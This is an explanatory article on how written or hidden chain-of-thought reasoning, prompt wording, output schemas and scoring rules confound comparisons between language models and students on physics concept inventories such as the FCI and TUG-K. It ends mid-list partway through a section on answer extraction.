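# Chain-of-thought prompting as a confound when language models take multiple-choice tests made for students

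## Student tests, language models and written reasoning

Researchers who want to gauge a language model often give it a multiple-choice test made for students and compare its score with a student average. Both are marked with the same answer key, but the responses can be very different. Polverini and Gregorcic (2023), in *Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics*, ran one such comparison in October 2023, shortly after ChatGPT-4 became able to read images. They uploaded a screenshot of each of the test's 26 questions without adding instructions, and opened a new conversation for each attempt. They collected 60 responses to each question, or 1,560 in all. ChatGPT never replied with only the letter of an option (A to E). Most of its responses began with a written strategy for solving the problem and gave an option afterwards. In the half of the data that the researchers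 coded in detail, 22 correct answers lacked the reasoning, a description of the graph, or both.

According to the instructions printed in *Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics-v2*, an earlier edition of the test, students have about an hour, mark their answers in pencil on a computer sheet, and may use scratch paper. Some presumably write out their working, but only the marks on the sheet count.

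### What a concept inventory is for

The Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics (TUG-K) covers graphs of position, velocity and acceleration. It is a concept inventory, a validated multiple-choice test of understanding whose wrong options reflect common student errors. *Best Practices for Administering Concept Inventories* (Madsen, McKagan and Sayre, 2014) counts more than 60 inventories in physics and astronomy alone, though it uses the term a little more broadly, to include a few open-ended tests.

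The most widely used of these tests is the Force Concept Inventory (FCI), which has 30 questions on elementary mechanics. *Polarising questions in the Force Concept Inventory* (2021) gives its length as 30 minutes. One item (a question with its options) concerns a truck that collides with a small car. The two vehicles push on each other with equal force, by Newton's third law, but the typical answer, according to *Observations on teaching first-year physics*, is that the truck pushes harder.

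That answer is among the options because students believe it. Wrong options are called distractors, and the developers of an inventory collect them from students. In the usual procedure, as Madsen and colleagues describe it, researchers interview students or give them open-ended questions, look for patterns in the mistakes, and write options that cover the most common wrong ideas in the students' own words. They then try the items on other students, usually in interviews, to check that those who pick the right option do so for the right reason. Experts review the questions, large groups take the test, and the developers revise it again. *Exploring the Structure of Misconceptions in the Force Concept Inventory* (2019) traces the FCI to a catalogue of "common sense concepts" that Halloun and Hestenes had compiled. One misconception behind the FCI's distractors is that a moving object must have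 a force acting on it in the direction of its motion.

The TUG-K was developed in much the same way. Students often read a graph as a picture, expecting a velocity graph for a bicycle ride over hills to look like the hills, and they confuse the height of a line with its slope. In *Testing student interpretation of kinematics graphs*, Beichner (1994) asked a group of students open-ended questions and used their most frequent mistakes as distractors. Such distractors strongly attract students. Madsen and colleagues report that instructors often see students score well below what the instructors would expect from guessing. Nobody designed these older tests around the mistakes of language models, so an item that is hard for students may not be hard for a model, or the other way round.

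Overall difficulty is also tuned to students. Beichner explains that, in testing theory, an average near 50% is best for a research test because it spreads the scores out most. If a proportion *p* of students answer an item correctly, the variance of the scores on that item is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half. Beichner dropped one objective, reading the coordinates of a point off a graph, because nearly all students could do it, so items testing it would do little to distinguish between them. On the final version of his test, 524 high school and college students averaged 40% after taking a course on the subject. A score of 50% on such a test is therefore not comparable to half marks on a school exam, and it does not mean that someone knows half of kinematics.

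Instructors mostly use inventories to judge teaching. They give the test before a course and again after it, and compare the class averages, often as a normalized gain:

normalized gain = (post-test average − pre-test average) / (100% − pre-test average)

A class that moves from 40% to 70% has a gain of 0.5, half of what it could have gained. Madsen and colleagues note that lucky guesses inflate absolute scores somewhat, but that this inflation largely cancels in the difference between two scores. A model takes no course between two sittings, so researchers have only its absolute score. Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, acknowledge that their study of GPT-4o departs from normal practice here. They still think student results give physics educators a more meaningful comparison than benchmarks built for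 engineers. That seems right, as long as the comparison is treated as rough.

### How a model arrives at a letter

A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large amount of text. It generates a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. The model then repeats the computation with the longer text as input.

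The software usually picks tokens partly by chance, which is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, and in the simplest case the same prompt yields the same response every time. Above zero, it sometimes picks less probable tokens. For example, if a model has to give its letter at once and the probabilities at a temperature of 1 are 80% for B and 20% for C, they become 94% and 6% at 0.5, and 67% and 33% at 2. Polverini and Gregorcic made 60 runs of each item, where a run is one independent submission in a fresh conversation. The runs differed from one another because the ChatGPT application uses a temperature above zero. Polverini and Gregorcic treated the runs as 60 completed tests but warned that these reflect patterns in the training data, not any individual's understanding.

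A model that answers with only a letter samples once, while one that writes out its reasoning first samples hundreds of times, and an unlucky word near the start can affect everything after it, including the letter. But written reasoning also helps the model. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) describes each new word as the product of a single pass through the network, with no built-in workspace for trying out a solution and reviewing it. The model can, however, re-read the question and everything it has written so far, so its own text works as an external short-term memory, much as a notepad does for a person.

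A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model generates before its final answer. The word "reasoning" may be misleading here. Polverini and Gregorcic use it as shorthand for text that reads like a coherent argument, and they caution that the process behind the text is very different from human reasoning.

### From a prompting trick to a trained habit

In 2022, users had to prompt language models to write out their reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples into the prompt, each with a question, the steps and the answer, and large models followed the pattern. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the share of correct answers more than doubled for the largest GPT and PaLM models. The method helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts)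 or more, and on single-step problems it did little or made results worse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the size threshold has since come down as developers fine-tune models to answer this way.

Two of the control experiments by Wei and colleagues are important for multiple-choice testing. Accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning when the model gave its answer before the reasoning, and also when it printed a row of dots in place of the steps. For those models, at least, the benefit depended on writing real steps before the answer, when they could still affect the choice of letter.

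*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that chain-of-thought prompting can work without worked examples. Beginning the model's answer with "Let's think step by step" raised accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. On two multiple-choice sets, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 33.5% for algebra problems but fell from 68.8% to 64.6% for commonsense questions. Concept inventories require little calculation and a lot of understanding, so they do not clearly resemble either set, and a gain on arithmetic may not carry over to them.

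In the summer of 2023, Polverini and Gregorcic noticed that ChatGPT was increasingly reasoning step by step in its answers to physics questions without being asked. They suspected that OpenAI had added a standing instruction which users do not see. *Performance of ChatGPT on tasks involving physics visual representations* (Polverini, Melin and colleagues, 2024) draws the same inference about ChatGPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o, which nearly always gave reasons for their answers. The behaviour may also come from training. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attributes it in many current models to training data full of step-by-step solutions. The source matters when a researcher uses a model through a programming interface, because a standing instruction belongs to the chat application and may be absent there, while trained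 behaviour remains.

Hagendorff and colleagues compared how often people and language models write out their reasoning, in a paper they later extended to GPT-4. They used 150 short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer, such as one that asks for the price of a ball that costs a dollar less than a bat. Without being asked for reasoning, ChatGPT-3.5 included it in 97% of its responses and ChatGPT-4 in about 85%. GPT-3-davinci-003, an older model, never did. Of the several hundred people who took the same kinds of puzzle, only one described how they had reached their answer. When the researchers asked for the shortest possible answer and no explanation, neither ChatGPT model wrote any reasoning.

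Models also differ in how they answer when the prompt doesn't ask for reasoning. Pushkin and colleagues gave one word problem to two mid-sized models with no further instruction. Mathstral, which its developers had tuned for mathematics, worked through the steps and reached the right answer, 15 liters. Llama 3.1 opened with "16 liters", reached 15 partway through its working, and then returned to 16. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised Llama's score on the whole of GSM8K by about 14 percentage points. Mathstral, which was already writing out its steps, gained about 2.

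Since 2024 developers have trained models to reason before they respond. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* describes how its o1 model learned, through reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outcomes), to refine its chain of thought, catch mistakes and switch approach when one fails. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a similar recipe for a model whose weights anyone can download. Claude and Gemini 3 also have reasoning modes, and Qwen3 has a switch that turns reasoning on or off within one model, as *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) records. Much of this text is hidden reasoning, which the model generates before its visible response, often under the control of a reasoning-effort setting. The user may see a summary of it or nothing at all, so a model can now generate pages of reasoning before a reply that shows only a single letter.

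### The confound

A confound is a difference in test conditions that could explain a difference in scores otherwise attributed to ability. Here, the model writes out a strategy, while the student marks a letter. If the model scores higher, it may understand more physics, or the writing may have helped it, and it is impossible to tell which from the two scores alone. Equal scores are just as hard to interpret. ChatGPT's average on the TUG-K was close to the student sample's, but ChatGPT wrote out its reasoning.

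A recent case shows how much can hang on this. Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, tested GPT-5.2 on 21 new items about relative motion. It scored 73% with hidden reasoning switched off and 85–86% with it on, against 62% for 267 first-year students. The model's lead over the same students roughly doubled with a change of setting. And "off" did not mean that the model answered cold, because the standard prompt already had it describe the picture and derive the physics in writing before it gave a letter. (OpenAI's interface does not let users fix the temperature while reasoning is on, so that changed as well.)

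In a direct-answer condition, the model must give its option letter before any reasoning. In a written-reasoning condition, the prompt tells the model to write its reasoning before choosing an option, as Tufino and colleagues did. In a default condition, the model gets the item with no instruction on how to respond, as with Polverini and Gregorcic's bare screenshots, and may reason in writing anyway. Hidden reasoning can be on or off in any of these conditions, so researchers have to report it separately. Elicitation means whatever in the prompt, output format or settings leads a model to produce a chain of thought.

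Neither the direct-answer condition nor the written-reasoning condition reproduces what a student does. Students think before they mark an answer, and they have scratch paper. In the direct-answer condition, the model also submits only a letter, but if it must start with that letter and hidden reasoning is off, it can't work through the question first. The written-reasoning condition lets it do so, but imposes a way of working that students were never asked to follow. In the default condition, whether the model reasons before answering depends on how the developer built it.

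Anyone who runs such a comparison or judges a published one faces three questions. What changes in the response when the model reasons in writing first? How much does that change this model's score on this test? Given both answers, which parts of the result can we reasonably compare with students' results?

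## Setting and recording whether the model reasons before it answers

A language model generates each token from the text before it, so an explanation can change the answer letter only if it comes before the letter. Researchers influence this order, sometimes unintentionally, through the prompt, the role they give the model, the output format, the token limit and the reasoning-effort setting, and overlooking one of these can undo the effect of the others.

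### How text before the letter changes the letter

Write *q* for the item together with any instructions, and *a* for one of the option letters. In the direct-answer condition, with hidden reasoning off, the model computes a probability for each letter straight from the item. The chance of option *a* is

p(*a* | *q*)

where the bar means "given". In the written-reasoning condition, the model first generates a passage of reasoning, *r*, and then computes the probabilities of the letters with both the item and the passage as input. It could have written many different passages, so the overall chance of *a* is an average over all of them, weighted by how likely the model is to write each one:

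sum over all *r* of p(*r* | *q*) × p(*a* | *q*, *r*)

Hidden reasoning enters the calculation in the same way. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes a model that reasons this way as sampling a reasoning text and then sampling its visible response given that text.

As an example, suppose a model writes sound reasoning about an item in 80% of runs, and then picks the right letter 95% of the time. After faulty reasoning it is right only 10% of the time. (Blind guessing among five options would give 20%, but faulty reasoning about a concept inventory item often leads straight to a distractor.) The chance of a correct answer is

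0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.76 + 0.02 = 0.78

If the same model is right 50% of the time when it has to answer immediately, written reasoning raises its score on this item by 28 percentage points without adding to its knowledge of physics.

Written reasoning can also lower the score. With the other figures unchanged, the model scores higher with it than with a direct answer only if more than about 47% of the passages are sound. If only 30% are, the score drops to about 36%. This could happen on an item with a graph that the model usually misreads when describing it in words.

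Here p(*a* | *q*) means the chance that *a* is the very next token, which the model has to compute in a single pass. The two expressions can therefore differ. They would be equal if p(*a* | *q*) meant the chance of ending up at *a* by any route, because summing over every possible *r* would then give back p(*a* | *q*).

Instructions can affect both factors in the sum. Asking for a description of the graph first changes which passages the model is likely to write. Asking for the option that fits the reasoning probably makes the letter depend more on the passage, which helps when the passage is sound and removes some lucky correct answers when it is not.

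The calculation assumes that the model generates its response from left to right, as mainstream chatbots do. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) is about diffusion language models, which can fill in the parts of a response in a different order. With such a model, an answer at the start of the response may not have been generated first.

### The prompt and the role

For *AI and the FCI*, West (2023) gave ChatGPT 23 of the FCI's 30 items in early 2023, replacing figures with descriptions where necessary. West wanted to stay as close as possible to the conditions students face. Each item ended with a request for "a letter (A, B, C, D, or E) and a brief explanation" of the reasoning.

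This wording mentions the letter first. If ChatGPT followed that order, it chose an option before writing any reasoning, then generated an explanation to go with it. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, reasoning after the answer was no better than no reasoning. But West's wording didn't forbid ChatGPT from explaining first, so to tell whether it reasoned before answering, one has to check where the letter appears in each response as well as read the prompt.

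Kortemeyer and colleagues specified the order of reasoning and answering more clearly. They told GPT-4o to consider the situation carefully, "document your reasoning, and only then pick the answer choice" that agrees with it. Both studies asked for an explanation and report scores on the FCI, but anyone who compares the scores to see how much the models have improved is also comparing two ways of responding.

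Researchers who want to fix the order of reasoning and answer have to state it in the prompt. *Thinking Out of Order* contains a pair of prompts for numerical problems that researchers could adapt. In one, the model must explain its reasoning under the heading "Reasoning:" and then give the result under "Answer:". In the other, it must start its response with "Answer:", with "no text before it", and give its reasoning afterwards. For a concept inventory, the direct-answer instruction could be "Start your response with one letter from A to E and write nothing before it", and the written-reasoning instruction could be "Explain your reasoning step by step, then give one letter from A to E on the last line". Models don't always follow such instructions, so researchers still need to check the responses.

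The content of the requested reasoning matters as well as its position. Tufino and colleagues had the models describe the picture and derive the physics before answering so that they could trace each error to a stage of the response. They acknowledge that any prompt is an intervention. Requiring the description could carry an early misreading into the physics or help the model attend to relevant details. They did not try other prompts, so they could not tell which effect was stronger.

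Many interfaces also accept a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. Kortemeyer and colleagues used one to tell GPT-4o that it was a physics and mathematics expert, strongly favoured correct answers over rapid ones, worked through calculations step by step, and looked at graphics more than once if necessary. Students who take the FCI get no such instructions and have a time limit. The system prompt is therefore a difference between the model's test and the students' test, in addition to the written reasoning.

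The overlap between the role and the prompt also makes the condition harder to change. If someone deleted the sentence about documenting the reasoning to turn this set-up into a direct-answer test, the role would still call for step-by-step work. Kortemeyer and colleagues say that the role and the prompt overlap somewhat, and that their prompts may not be the best choice.

In a separate experiment, West instead told ChatGPT to answer as a novice high-school student who does not yet understand Newton's laws, and to give its best guess. West wanted to see whether teachers could use ChatGPT to preview how a beginner might think. A score from that prompt would measure how well ChatGPT imitates a beginner rather than how much physics it can do.

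### Why a bare image still produces reasoning

A tester could avoid influencing the model by giving it no instructions. Polverini and Gregorcic (2024) tried this with eight chatbots in *Evaluating vision-capable chatbots in interpreting kinematics graphs*, using screenshots of the TUG-K items. Copilot and two versions of Gemini did not accept an image without text, so for those they added "Answer the question in the image." They collected 30 responses per item from each chatbot, and none of them was only a letter. The chatbots described the task, proposed a strategy or justified their choice, much as ChatGPT had done in the 2023 study.

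An image-only prompt creates a default condition. This is a reasonable way to find out what a student would see after uploading a screenshot, but it does not show how the model performs without written reasoning.

A prompt that doesn't specify whether to reason first may produce more than one kind of response. In the vast majority of cases, the chosen option stood either at the beginning of the response or at the end. A response that opens with the letter is a direct answer followed by a justification, whereas one that ends with the letter may have drawn on everything before it. The average score combines the two, and the mix could differ between chatbots or change with an update. Researchers can at least record whether any reasoning comes before the letter in each response. They should compare the two groups' scores with care, because a model may tend to open with the letter on items that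 are easy for it.

Tools can also add text before the model gives its answer letter. By the spring of 2024, ChatGPT-4 had a plug-in that ran Python code inside the chat, and Polverini and Gregorcic collected responses with and without it. Code and its output become part of the model's input, just as a written explanation does. In the chat applications, they could not set the temperature or the length of the response. Copilot offered "creative", "balanced" and "precise" modes, and they chose "balanced". The mode is worth recording even if nobody outside the company knows exactly what it changes.

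### Output format and the order of fields

Researchers who collect thousands of responses often ask for structured output so that a program can find the answer letter. The usual format is JSON, in which each piece of information has a named field. A schema specifies which fields the response must contain.

The schema that Kortemeyer and colleagues used starts with a description of the problem. It then lists the question number, an explanation and the chosen answer for each question, in that order. They included the description and the explanation specifically to trigger a chain of thought. In their sample response, GPT-4o restates a question about a positive charge at rest in a magnetic field, explains that the magnetic force depends on the charge's velocity, which is zero, and then gives the letter "e". If someone swapped the explanation and answer fields and the model followed the new order,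 it would have to choose the letter before writing the explanation, even though the prompt still told it to reason first.

Some of their screenshots contained several items about one situation, such as FCI items 8 to 11, which all concern the same hockey puck. GPT-4o answered such items in one response, so its explanation and letter for item 8 were part of its input for item 9, and an early mistake could carry over. West avoided this by rewriting items so that each could stand alone. The two approaches are different tests, though neither is clearly wrong, since students see the linked items together.

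Field order can also go wrong without anyone noticing. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested how format requirements affect language models' performance. One task was to join the last letters of several words, which is much easier to do in steps than all at once. GPT-3.5 Turbo did significantly worse in JSON mode, which guarantees valid JSON, than when the prompt merely asked for JSON. The researchers had wanted the reasoning first, but every JSON-mode response put the answer before the reason, so they got direct answers in what was meant to be a chain-of-thought test.

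OpenAI later introduced a stricter mode that makes the response follow a given schema. With it, GPT-4o-mini scored 86% on the same task, compared with 76% in JSON mode and 83% in prose. On classification tasks, where the model chooses from a fixed list, JSON mode often did as well as prose or better. Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers prevented some errors. A concept inventory also has a fixed list of answers, but its items often require several steps of reasoning, so results from either kind of task may not apply to it.

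More recently, Lee and colleagues tested whether the format itself lowers accuracy, apart from the order of fields. They compared free prose with JSON and three other formats in ten models with hidden reasoning off. The six models with downloadable weights generally did worse with a required format. Requesting the format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and using software to block any token that would break the format lowered it by another 1.6. Three of the four commercial models lost little or no accuracy from the request alone, although one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, did badly when the software enforced formats other than JSON.

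Of their tests, GPQA-Diamond is the most relevant to concept inventories. It has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Only 7 of the 48 comparisons for the downloadable models were statistically significant, but a test this small can't rule out losses of several points. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model answer freely and converting the response to the required format in a second step. Researchers with few items can do the same, or read the responses themselves.

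Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, likewise attribute most of the apparent damage to prompts and formats that earlier studies had not matched. They also prove that blocking invalid tokens cannot lower the chance of a correct answer if the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning stay the same and the correct answer remains available. For example, suppose the first token of a response is the correct letter 50% of the time, a wrong letter 30%, and a word such as "The" 20%. Allowing only letters raises the correct letter's share to 50/80, or 62.5%.

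The requirement that the reasoning stay the same matters here, because a rule that allows only letters also removes any chain of thought that "The" would have opened. Suppose those runs would have reached the right option 78% of the time, as in the earlier example. Without the rule, the total would have been 50% + 20% × 78%, or about 66%, so the rule lowers the score. This may also be why Lee and colleagues found that blocking tokens lowered scores slightly, since in their single-response runs the software constrained any reasoning in the response along with the answer. A letters-only rule is a good way to enforce a direct-answer condition, but a paper should report it as part of that condition.

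Field names and descriptions can act as instructions too. A field called "explanation" with the description "one short sentence" will probably elicit less reasoning than one with the description "full derivation". *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (2026) tests how models respond to definitions in different places. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 scored 91% when the system prompt gave the definitions as prose and 79% when it gave them in a block of JSON. With reasoning at medium, it scored 100% with both formats. The paper treats this effect as minor compared with that of moving the definitions from the prompt to the schema. For a concept inventory study, it is safest to publish the whole schema, including the descriptions, and to check the order of the fields in the raw responses.

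### Hidden reasoning and token limits

Turning down the reasoning effort limits a model's hidden reasoning but does not remove reasoning that the prompt or schema requests in the visible response, so GPT-5.2 still wrote out the physics when Tufino and colleagues set its effort to "none". To avoid both kinds, researchers have to switch off the hidden reasoning and remove every request for visible reasoning.

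If a study doesn't set the reasoning level, the provider's default applies. Tufino and colleagues did not specify a thinking level for the two Gemini models, and Google's interface defaults to "high". All three models got the same prompt, but the Gemini models could reason both before and within the visible response, while GPT-5.2 in its main runs could reason only within it. The researchers therefore treat the differences between the models' scores as descriptive. With hidden reasoning on, GPT-5.2's score came close to Gemini 3 Pro's.

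Hidden reasoning is easier to overlook when the prompt demands a single letter, because the response looks like a direct answer. Many programming interfaces report the number of hidden reasoning tokens, which is better evidence of whether the model reasoned than the look of the response. But even a count of zero doesn't show that the model answered without reasoning. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), better pretraining and some changes in architecture improve models' ability to reason without a written chain of thought.

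Kortemeyer and colleagues limited each response to 1,000 tokens. For four linked items in one screenshot, that leaves fewer than 250 tokens per item, since the description of the problem counts too. A model that reaches the limit before it gives a letter produces a non-answer. If long explanations are more common on hard items, a tight limit will lower the score on those items. On some interfaces, hidden reasoning also counts towards the limit, so a model set to high effort can reach it before writing anything visible.

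A very low token limit does not reliably produce direct answers. If a model tends to begin with "The graph shows", a limit of one token yields "The", which is not an answer. The researcher has to change how the response begins, with an explicit instruction or a rule that allows only letters.

### What to record

Companies can retire a model before anyone can repeat a study that used it. Tufino and colleagues tested a version of Gemini 3 Pro that Google released in November 2025 and retired in March 2026. When they wanted to repeat the runs at a different temperature, they had to use its successor, with the thinking level at "medium" as the closest match. Later readers may have only the published settings and raw responses to work from, so researchers should keep both.

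For every condition, the record should include:

- the exact model version, the dates of the runs, and whether the researchers used a chat application or a programming interface
- the full user prompt and system prompt, with a note if the system prompt is unknown
- whether each item was an image or text, and how many items went into one submission
- the output format, with the complete schema if there was one
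- the temperature, the token limit, the reasoning effort and any tools, including the values of default settings where the developer publishes them

The table lists what else to record for each condition.

| Condition | How to set it | What else to record |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, hidden reasoning off | Require one letter at the start. Remove requests for reasoning from the prompt, role and schema. Set reasoning effort to off. | Any letters-only rule; the share of responses with text before the letter |
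| Direct answer, hidden reasoning on | Use the same prompt and format, but choose a reasoning-effort level. | The number of hidden reasoning tokens, if available; the share of responses with visible text before the letter |
| Default | Submit the item with no instruction on how to respond. | Any minimal text that the application required; for each response, whether reasoning comes before the letter |
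| Written reasoning, hidden reasoning off | Ask for reasoning first and the letter last. In a schema, put the explanation field before the answer field. Set reasoning effort to off. | The steps that the prompt requires; the order of fields in the raw responses; the length of the visible reasoning; how many responses hit the token limit |
| Written reasoning, hidden reasoning on | Use the same prompt and format, but choose a reasoning-effort level. | The same details, plus the number of hidden reasoning tokens and whether they count towards the token limit |

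## Turning a written response into a scored letter

A scanner can read a student's answer sheet because each mark sits in one of five boxes, but a person or a program has to work out which option a model chose in a written response. Researchers call this step answer extraction. Long responses offer more chances to get it wrong, so errors tend to be more common when the model writes out its reasoning, and they can be mistaken for an effect of that reasoning.

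Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, found an extreme scoring error while testing whether a wrong hint lowers a model's accuracy. In one synthetic test, their program marked 154 of 400 responses correct without the hint and none of 400 with it, an apparent loss of 38.5 percentage points. When they read the responses, they found the right answer in all 800. The prompt had asked for a source marker after the answer, and the program treated the marker as part of the answer. The apparent loss arose because the model added the marker more often when it had seen the hint.

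### From response to letter

The coder, whether a person or a program, needs the whole response. Responses often discuss several options before giving an answer, and some give one answer, correct a mistake and switch to another. The coder scores the final answer, which may appear in the first line or the last.

If the response gives a letter, the coder checks that the item offers that letter and records it. The coder does this even when the letter contradicts the reasoning before it, since a student who accidentally marks the wrong box gets no credit either.

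Some responses give the content of an option but leave out the letter. In their study of eight chatbots, Polverini and Gregorcic recorded the matching letter whenever the wording was clear. They did this for 9.0% of the responses from Claude 3 Opus and 6.3% of those from Gemini 1.0 Ultra, but for no more than 2.4% from any other chatbot. A program that looked only for letters would have discarded all of these answers, and Claude would have been affected most because of how it phrased its responses.

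Matching a written answer to an option needs its own rule. "6 m" is clearly the option "6.0 m", but if the model calculates 5.6 m and no option matches, a coder who rounds to the nearest one is choosing the model's answer. Labels can also cause trouble. Some of Kortemeyer and colleagues' items had Roman numerals as options, so that option D read "IV". When GPT-4o answered "IV", they changed it to "d" by hand, which they did for 0.4% of responses. In screenshots with several items, GPT-4o sometimes numbered its answers after the scenarios in the picture instead of the items, and they corrected that by hand too.

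The remaining responses are non-answers, from which the coder cannot identify exactly one of the offered options. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) offers a definition that a concept inventory study could borrow, which counts a response as invalid if it contains no option letter, gives incompatible letters without a clear final one, refuses to answer, or gives a letter that the item doesn't offer. The first criterion needs an exception for answers given in words. Coders should also record the cause of each non-answer, because a response cut off by the token limit reflects a fault in the set-up, while a model's conclusion that no option is correct is part of its performance.

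Comparing the letter with the answer key is usually simple, but a few inventories have unusual marking rules. On the Brief Electricity and Magnetism Assessment, how 4 of the 31 items are marked depends on the answers to earlier items. Kortemeyer and colleagues marked each item separately, which helped the model on two of the four and hurt it on the other two. That hardly matters in a survey of 54 inventories, but a study comparing the model with students on this one test should mark the model's answers by the same rules as the students'.

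### How often there is no letter

In the eight-chatbot study, 8% to 15% of each chatbot's responses were non-answers, with most chatbots near 10%. Polverini and Gregorcic counted every non-answer as wrong.

ChatGPT-4 failed to answer in 8% of responses in both October 2023 and April 2024, but the reasons given changed. In October the reason was usually a lack of information needed to solve the task, and sometimes an inability to decide between two options. In April some responses also left the next step to the user. One offered to calculate a more accurate slope if the user could supply better data. Another described the graph to look for and offered to tell the user which option matched. Nobody replied, because each run consisted of a single message. In an ordinary chat the answer might have come in the next turn, so some of these non-answers are a product of the test procedure.

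The code plug-in made non-answers much more common. ChatGPT-4 used it in 70% of its responses to six of the items, and two-thirds of the responses that used it were non-answers, often because ChatGPT asked for permission to continue.

Kortemeyer and colleagues, who required structured output with a field for the letter, got no valid answer in only 0.6% of responses. It is tempting to credit the format, but too much else differed:

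- The eight chatbots took one test in which every item depends on a graph. GPT-4o took 54 inventories, with many items in plain text, where it can't misread a graph and arrive at a value that no option matches.
- The chatbots got a bare screenshot or a single sentence of instruction, while GPT-4o got a prompt that told it to pick an option.
- Most of the eight chatbots ran on other models. ChatGPT-4o was among them and had a rate of at least 8%, which makes for a closer comparison, but the version, the prompt and the test were still different.

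A required field may also turn non-answers into guesses, because a model that would have written "none of these" in prose may enter a letter instead. The rate of non-answers then falls even though the model understands the questions no better.

Better evidence comes from *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025), which varied the prompt while keeping the models and the benchmark the same. With written reasoning, 29 of 250 responses (11.6%) were non-answers, compared with 5 of 250 (2%) when the prompt fixed the format of the answer. The prompt alone can therefore change the rate of non-answers several times over.

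Reasoning models can also reach the token limit before they finish reasoning. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, gave five of them a limit of 4,096 tokens on general multiple-choice questions. Depending on the model, between 2.8% and 6.8% of responses did not finish the reasoning, mainly because the model had started to repeat itself.

### What a non-answer is worth

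The treatment of non-answers can noticeably change how a model compares with students. In Polverini and Gregorcic's 2023 study, ChatGPT-4 answered 41.7% of the TUG-K items correctly and gave no answer to 8%, while the 471 students in the comparison sample averaged 47%.

Let *c* be the share of correct responses, *n* the share of non-answers and *k* the number of options, which is five on the TUG-K. There are four simple ways to compute the score.

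| Treatment of non-answers | Formula | ChatGPT's score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | *c* | 41.7% |
| Credit them at chance | *c* + *n*/*k* | 43.3% |
| Exclude them | *c*/(1 − *n*) | 45.3% |
| Count them as correct (upper bound) | *c* + *n* | 49.7% |

ChatGPT is behind the students in the first three rows and ahead of them in the fourth, so the scoring rule could reverse the ranking, though this is unlikely. To match the students, ChatGPT would have had to get about two-thirds of the unanswered items right if forced to choose. Almost all of its non-answers were on items 4 and 16, which it answered correctly in only 10% and 13% of runs.

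Item 4 shows a graph of an elevator's velocity, and the test-taker must work out how far the elevator moves in the first three seconds. ChatGPT typically chose the right method but misread the graph and arrived at a distance that wasn't among the answer options. If it had been forced to pick one, its choice would probably have been little better than a guess. When Polverini and Gregorcic replaced the graph with a description in words, ChatGPT picked the right option in all 60 runs, but that version no longer tests graph reading.

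When non-answers are excluded, the score depends on how the responses are averaged. The 45.3% in the table comes from pooling all the responses that contain an answer. The alternative is to compute a score for each item and then average the 26 scores. Items 4 and 16 had 120 ChatGPT runs between them, of which 14 were correct, and nearly all of the other 106 must have been non-answers to make up 8% of the whole data set. Excluding these leaves few responses, most of them correct. If ChatGPT never chose a wrong option on the two items, each would count as 100%, and the average for the test would rise to about 48.5%. This would put ChatGPT ahead of the students because of two items it rarely got right.

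Repeating a run until the model gives a letter has the same effect, because it also discards the non-answers for each item. These repeats are a scoring rule, even if a methods section mentions them only as a technical detail ("we resubmitted invalid responses").

Researchers who test language models have no common practice for scoring responses without a readable answer. *PetriBench* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, counts them as wrong. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) leaves them out of the accuracy and reports the share of valid responses separately, warning that high accuracy among valid responses doesn't show that a model reliably gives them. The standard program for MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with up to ten options per question, picks a letter at random when it can't find one, as *ABCD* (2026) describes, so non-answers get credit at the rate of chance. *When Synthetic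 Users Fail* (2026) excludes non-answers but also gives the score with each one counted as a failure, because they may be spread unevenly over the questions, as they certainly were on the TUG-K.

For a comparison with students, the best main rule is to count non-answers as wrong, since a blank on an answer sheet also earns nothing. However, a student who gets stuck may guess, and will be right about one time in five, while a model given only a screenshot hasn't been told to choose an option. Allowing for this adds 1.6 percentage points to the model's score in the TUG-K case. A study should therefore publish the rate of non-answers for each condition along with the score, so that readers can work out the other rows. It can also avoid much of the problem by telling the model to choose one option even if none seems to fit, provided that every condition includes the same sentence.

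### People, patterns and reader models

Polverini and Gregorcic each coded all 6,240 responses from the eight chatbots by hand. They agreed on 97.4% to 99.6% of the responses, depending on the chatbot, before discussing their differences, and on all of them afterwards. This took each of them about ten full working days. At that pace, 30 runs of a 26-item test in two conditions, or 1,560 responses, would take each coder two and a half days. Reading every response is therefore practical for a study of a single inventory, and it avoids most of the difficulties described below.

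Larger studies mostly rely on pattern matching, in which a program searches for phrases such as "the answer is" followed by a letter. Jo and colleagues tested how much the choice of pattern matters. They ran five reasoning models on MMLU, a large benchmark of four-option questions on academic subjects, and extracted the answers in five ways:

- a strict rule that accepted only a few exact phrases, such as "The answer is"
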